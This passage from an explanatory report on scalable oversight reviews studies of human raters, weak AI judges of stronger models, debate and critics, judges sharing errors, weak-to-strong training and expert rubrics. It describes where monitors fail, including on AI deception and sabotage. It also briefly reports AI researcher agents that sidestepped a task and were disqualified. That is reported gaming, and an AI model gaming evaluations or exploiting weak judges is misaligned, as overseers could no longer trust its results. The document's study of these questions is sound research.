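Choosing judges carefully looks promising. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, though some of that could be luck, since the researchers only identified them as the best afterwards. Luck is less likely to explain the differences between the ten people who researched the law, surgery and Lojban questions without AI answers. If they had all been equally good, their scores on 48 questions would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points, but it was 12. Companies could find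 good judges by testing people on questions with known answers. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions well, which may have contributed to the 88% accuracy.

Practice may also help. Jain and colleagues' raters correctly judged 75.1% of Gemini's sentences in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, both times without AI help. Some of the improvement may be because better raters were more likely to return. The later figure was still below the AI fact-checker's 87.7%.

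There is little evidence that paying for accuracy improves it. In the second part of their freelancer experiment, Recchia and colleagues offered $15 for every right answer, almost doubling the pay per question. The freelancers without a list of suggestions were right 74% of the time, the same as before. They could also take longer than 20 minutes, but few did. In the experiment with conversations, a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no difference either. A bonus makes people try harder but doesn't help them judge which of two plausible legal arguments is correct.

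Another approach is to use human raters only where they are better than the AI. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above a cut-off, and otherwise used the majority verdict of several people. People decided 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or about 15%. On these sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people also saw the quotations that the AI had found, their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of these sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences, so these gains may be slightly too high.

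Xu and colleagues tried the same method on a wider range of tasks and chose their cut-offs on separate questions. It improved on the AI's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. People were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing correctly between them would have raised accuracy from the AI's 69% to about 78%. But the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong, so its confidence did not show which questions to give to people. On questions about whether an AI system was deceiving someone or secretly sabotaging its work, using its confidence to choose was no better than choosing at random. These are among the questions on which companies would most like a reliable human check.

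The right kind of help also changes over time. In the later round of Jain and colleagues' study, the quotations that had helped inexperienced raters no longer made a difference. Showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than working alone.

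## Weaker AI models judging stronger ones

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues' main result on debate, for example, came from only about 92 people. Many researchers therefore have a weak AI model, instead of a person, judge the work of a stronger model.

### How well weak models stand in for people

Researchers can set the expertise gap between two AI models by choosing which models to pair, and measure it by having each solve the same tasks alone. Collecting thousands of judgements costs little. The tasks usually have known answers, so researchers can easily check whether the weaker model judged correctly.

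The analogy has limits. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that today's strong models learned from text by people who could already do the tasks well. If a future model has abilities that no human has, it can't have learned them that way, and it may be harder to get the model to use them for the rater's benefit. It would also probably be good at predicting what human raters will say, so it could easily learn to repeat their mistakes. Today's models have had less reason to learn to predict what a small AI model would say.

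Weak models may also make different mistakes from people. Carro and colleagues found that debate led people, but not weaker AI models, to correct their judgements. Results with AI judges are therefore most useful when they show why judging succeeds or fails, because researchers can then ask whether the same cause would affect people.

### Judging an answer without knowing it

Kruger and Dunning believed that people who cannot answer a question cannot mark other people's answers to it either. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI models, one question at a time. Eleven models answered questions from 21 sets of tasks, then judged whether three other models' answers to the same questions were right. The largest test used 1,400 multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects.

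The judges seemed to do far better on questions they had answered correctly themselves. Lin and colleagues scored them by F1, which is high when a judge approves most of the right answers and few wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, the judges scored 86 to 91 out of 100 where they had answered correctly and 33 to 55 where they had not.

Much of this difference could arise because F1 depends on the share of answers that are right. Questions that one model gets wrong tend to be hard, so other models often get them wrong too. A judge that approves every answer without reading it gets an F1 of 89 if 80% of the answers are right, but only 33 if 20% are. The real judges also leaned towards approval, and the share of answers they called right was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the true share.

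Lin and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between answering a question correctly and correctly judging another answer to it, after adjusting for whether the judged answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions, the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.29. Being able to answer a question helped a little, but the judges often failed to apply that ability when judging. Even very large models such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60 when judging wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves.

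One remedy is to show the judge its own earlier answer as a reference. How well a model judged then depended much more on how well it answered, with the correlations rising to between 0.41 and 0.59. Judging improved only for models that could answer more than about half of the multiple-choice questions. Like Carla, the student in the earlier example who marked her classmates' tests by comparing them with her own, a judge that relies on its own answers will reject a right answer whenever its own is wrong. The method therefore suits judges that are good at the task, and would probably make a much weaker judge worse.

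Most of the judges in this study were stronger than the models they judged. The study shows that solving and judging are partly separate abilities, but it does not test how well judges assess work from models much stronger than themselves.

### When the answers come from stronger models

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, sorted models into a weak group, which solved 17 to 26% of a set of difficult maths problems, and a strong group, which solved 42 to 50%. They then paired right and wrong solutions by the same model and trained three judges to pick the right one in each pair. A judge got credit only if it chose correctly when shown the pair in both orders, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

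The table shows the percentage of pairs that the judges got right on problems they had not seen in training. The trained judges come from the training method that worked best overall, out of three.

| Judge | Untrained, weak models' solutions | Untrained, strong models' solutions | Trained on weak, judging weak | Trained on weak, judging strong | Trained on strong, judging strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
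| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 27.8 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 33.8 | 29.1 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral 24B | 40.8 | 38.0 | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

Every judge trained on weak models' solutions did worse on strong models' solutions than on weak models' solutions, whichever training method the researchers used. The drop ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points and averaged 3.6. But untrained judges also did worse on the strong models' solutions, by an average of 3.5 points, so the training probably did not cause the drop. Both sets of solutions were for the same problems, which suggests that strong models' mistakes are harder to spot.

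Training new judges on strong models' solutions recovered between 0.3 and 7.6 points. These judges usually did slightly better on strong models' solutions than on weak ones, so the strong models' mistakes were not too hard for them to detect. Singh and colleagues also tried giving the old judges some extra training on strong models' solutions, which takes less compute than training new ones. They conclude that this works well, but it added only 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points to the three judges' raw scores, whereas new judges trained by the same method gained 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4.

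Both remedies require knowing which of the strong model's solutions are right. The researchers had an answer key, but people supervising a system whose answers nobody can check cannot retrain the judge this way.

The two groups of models were not very far apart in ability, so a loss of a few points is not necessarily small. Researchers can express wider gaps with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player should win half of their games against an equally rated opponent, and about 1 in 11 against an opponent rated 400 points higher. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated AI models on games in which one model tries to catch another misbehaving or misleading it. They estimated that oversight succeeds less often as the gap in general ability grows.

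### Giving the weak judge a critic

Debate is one way to help a judge assess a stronger system. In the experiments with people, it worked best when the debaters could quote a text that the judge had not read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without hidden information, on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from examples.

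A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In training, that verdict would serve as the reward, so a wrong verdict would reward a wrong solution or penalize a right one. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions without seeing the critic's response.

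The table shows how often each model solved the tasks alone and how much the critic improved the judge's score. The score is the average of two F1 figures, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone, proposer and judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions |
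| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | None |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 points |

Debate helped three of the five judges, including the one with by far the widest expertise gap. These judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. For training, this is more useful than rejecting fewer right solutions, because approving a wrong solution rewards bad reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second proposer did not produce the same gain.

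Judges gained when the critic was better at checking solutions than they already were. In the two pairs without a gain, critic and judge were about equally good at checking. The general idea that checking is easier than solving does not explain this difference, because the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at finding them in all five pairs.

These two judges also mostly stopped working through the problems themselves. Elasky and colleagues read a sample of the judges' reasoning for signs of such checking. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked for itself in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16 to 31% with one. Otherwise it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. The judges that benefited from debate kept checking in at least 90% of cases.

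The judges did just as well after reading only the opening statements of a debate as they did after also reading the replies, which changed few of their verdicts. A single independent critique gave nearly all of the benefit of a debate and took fewer resources.

This explanation is still tentative because the experiment had only five pairs, and the three successful pairs also contained the most capable models. The experiment also tested an easy kind of critic, since no model had to argue against its own verdict. The successful judges ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score, so using the critic's verdict directly would have worked about as well. A separate judge becomes valuable when the critic may be wrong or dishonest and the judge can tell. Elasky and colleagues did not test that case, and they did not train any model on the improved verdicts.

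### Judges that share the mistakes they should catch

A critic or judge is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. To measure this, researchers have to allow for the fact that two accurate models will often agree anyway. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for a total of 82%. A common measure of similarity is

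(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models are in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement. They then had nine AI judges decide, without an answer key, whether other models' answers to difficult questions were right. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For instance, a judge from the Qwen family approved 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% right against the Qwen model's 41%.

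Similarity and score still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers adjusted for the judged models' accuracy. The pattern also held for models from different companies. The most likely explanation is that a judge approves wrong answers it would have given itself, as Carla did with classmates who shared her misconceptions.

More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that mistakes were more similar among more accurate models, even those from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that errors were more strongly correlated among highly accurate graders. Mistakes in the answer keys may account for some of the correlation in both studies. If the trend continues, replacing a weak judge with a stronger one will reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones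 harder for other models to catch.

Adding similar judges can therefore create false confidence. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons between two AI systems, one system seemed significantly better based on a panel's judgments, but the difference was no longer significant after allowing for the judges' shared errors. Even clever voting rules cannot recover information the panel lacks, as Kohli also argues. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which mistakes they share.

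### Students that outperform their teacher

Weak-to-strong training aims to get good results from a weak model's verdicts even when they are often wrong, whereas the approaches described so far are useful only if the verdict is right. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023. They trained a small model on a task with correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. To see how well the large model could do, they also trained it on the correct answers.

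The strong model usually became more accurate than its teacher, even though it learned from labels that included the teacher's mistakes. The labels show the strong model which of its existing abilities to use. Suppose the teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative and often gets sarcastic ones wrong. The strong model already understands sarcasm from its earlier training, so it may learn that the task is to tell praise from criticism. That rule fits most of the labels and is simpler than the teacher's pattern of errors.

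Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2, a much earlier and smaller system. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions, which made it less likely to follow labels that conflicted with them. The results were much poorer for predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task companies rely on in RLHF.

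This differs from grading because the teacher never assesses the student's work, and could not do so reliably. Suppose the teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student on 80%. The student would score at most 90% against the teacher's labels, while a student that copied all of the teacher's answers, including the mistakes, would score 100%. Someone with only the teacher's labels would therefore prefer the worse student. Burns and colleagues needed the correct answers to know that the student had improved.

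More recently, Goel and colleagues repeated the method with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The strong models started at 75.1% accuracy, and their teachers, smaller models already trained for the task, reached 79.2%. After learning from their teachers, the strong models reached 82.5%, compared with a ceiling of 86.3%. They improved more when their mistakes differed from their teachers'. They also correctly answered 42% of the questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong, so they had learned something from the teacher as well as drawing on what they already knew.

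*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments in which adding more examples labelled by the teacher eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger. With enough examples, a student can presumably learn the teacher's mistakes too. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a filter that keeps only the labels most likely to be right. Students trained on those labels did nearly as well as students trained on correct answers, and each student could then teach a stronger one.

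Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used AI to improve the method. Two people first spent seven days tuning existing methods for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

One of the methods they found resembles Piech and colleagues' correction for student graders. It estimates when the teacher's labels are unreliable, combines those labels with the strong model's own predictions, and trains the student on the result. It then repeats the estimate using the student's predictions. This method recovered 78% of the gap.

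The 97% probably overstates what people could achieve without an answer key. The AI researchers could not see the correct answers, but they could submit unlimited attempts and have each one scored against those answers. Some also found ways to avoid the problem. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. The human researchers disqualified such entries.

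The best method also worked on other tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in programming. But on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the method that estimates the teacher's reliability improved accuracy by only half a point, which could be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they did not draw out the model's own opinions well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

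### Standards written by experts

An AI judge can follow experts' written standards instead of learning from a weak teacher's labels. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* with AI-written answers to questions about the news. Senior experts explained in interviews how they assessed such answers, and the researchers turned the experts' reasoning into written rules. One rule sorts every cited source into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial. Others cover how to treat questions that have a false premise or ask for an argument for one side.

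Two experts who had not written the standards applied them to new answers. The researchers then adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced expert verdicts on one set of answers, and tested it on another.

| What they judged | Agreement between two experts (1 is perfect) | AI judge's match with the final expert verdict (F1, out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
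| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The AI judge reproduced most of the experts' decisions, but the two columns use different measures, so they do not show that it was more consistent than the experts. The experts also agreed with each other much more than the psychiatrists who rated AI replies about mental health, though the psychiatrists had a rubric too. One reason may be that these standards break a broad judgement into narrow questions, such as whether a source is a think tank or a newspaper.

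To test whether a capable model needs expert guidance, Goldfarb and colleagues asked two AI coding agents to write their own rubrics for source quality. The expert-guided judge ranked sources more like the experts did, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.27 and 0.59 for the agents. It was also far better at identifying sources the experts considered bad.

This comparison favours the expert-guided judge. For example, the experts counted all commercial content as bad, but nobody had told the agents that, so some of the agents' disagreement with the experts may reflect a different definition rather than poorer judgement. The researchers also tuned the expert-guided judge on expert verdicts, which the agents never saw, so it is unclear how much of its success came from the written standards. The lead researchers work for Forum AI, the company that developed the method.

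Even the expert-guided judge did less well at rating the overall quality of an answer's sourcing, where its scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.37. The researchers have not yet published results for factual accuracy, which is harder to reduce to rules. The experts in *NewsBench* often disagreed about accuracy, so an AI judge would have a much less reliable standard to learn from.
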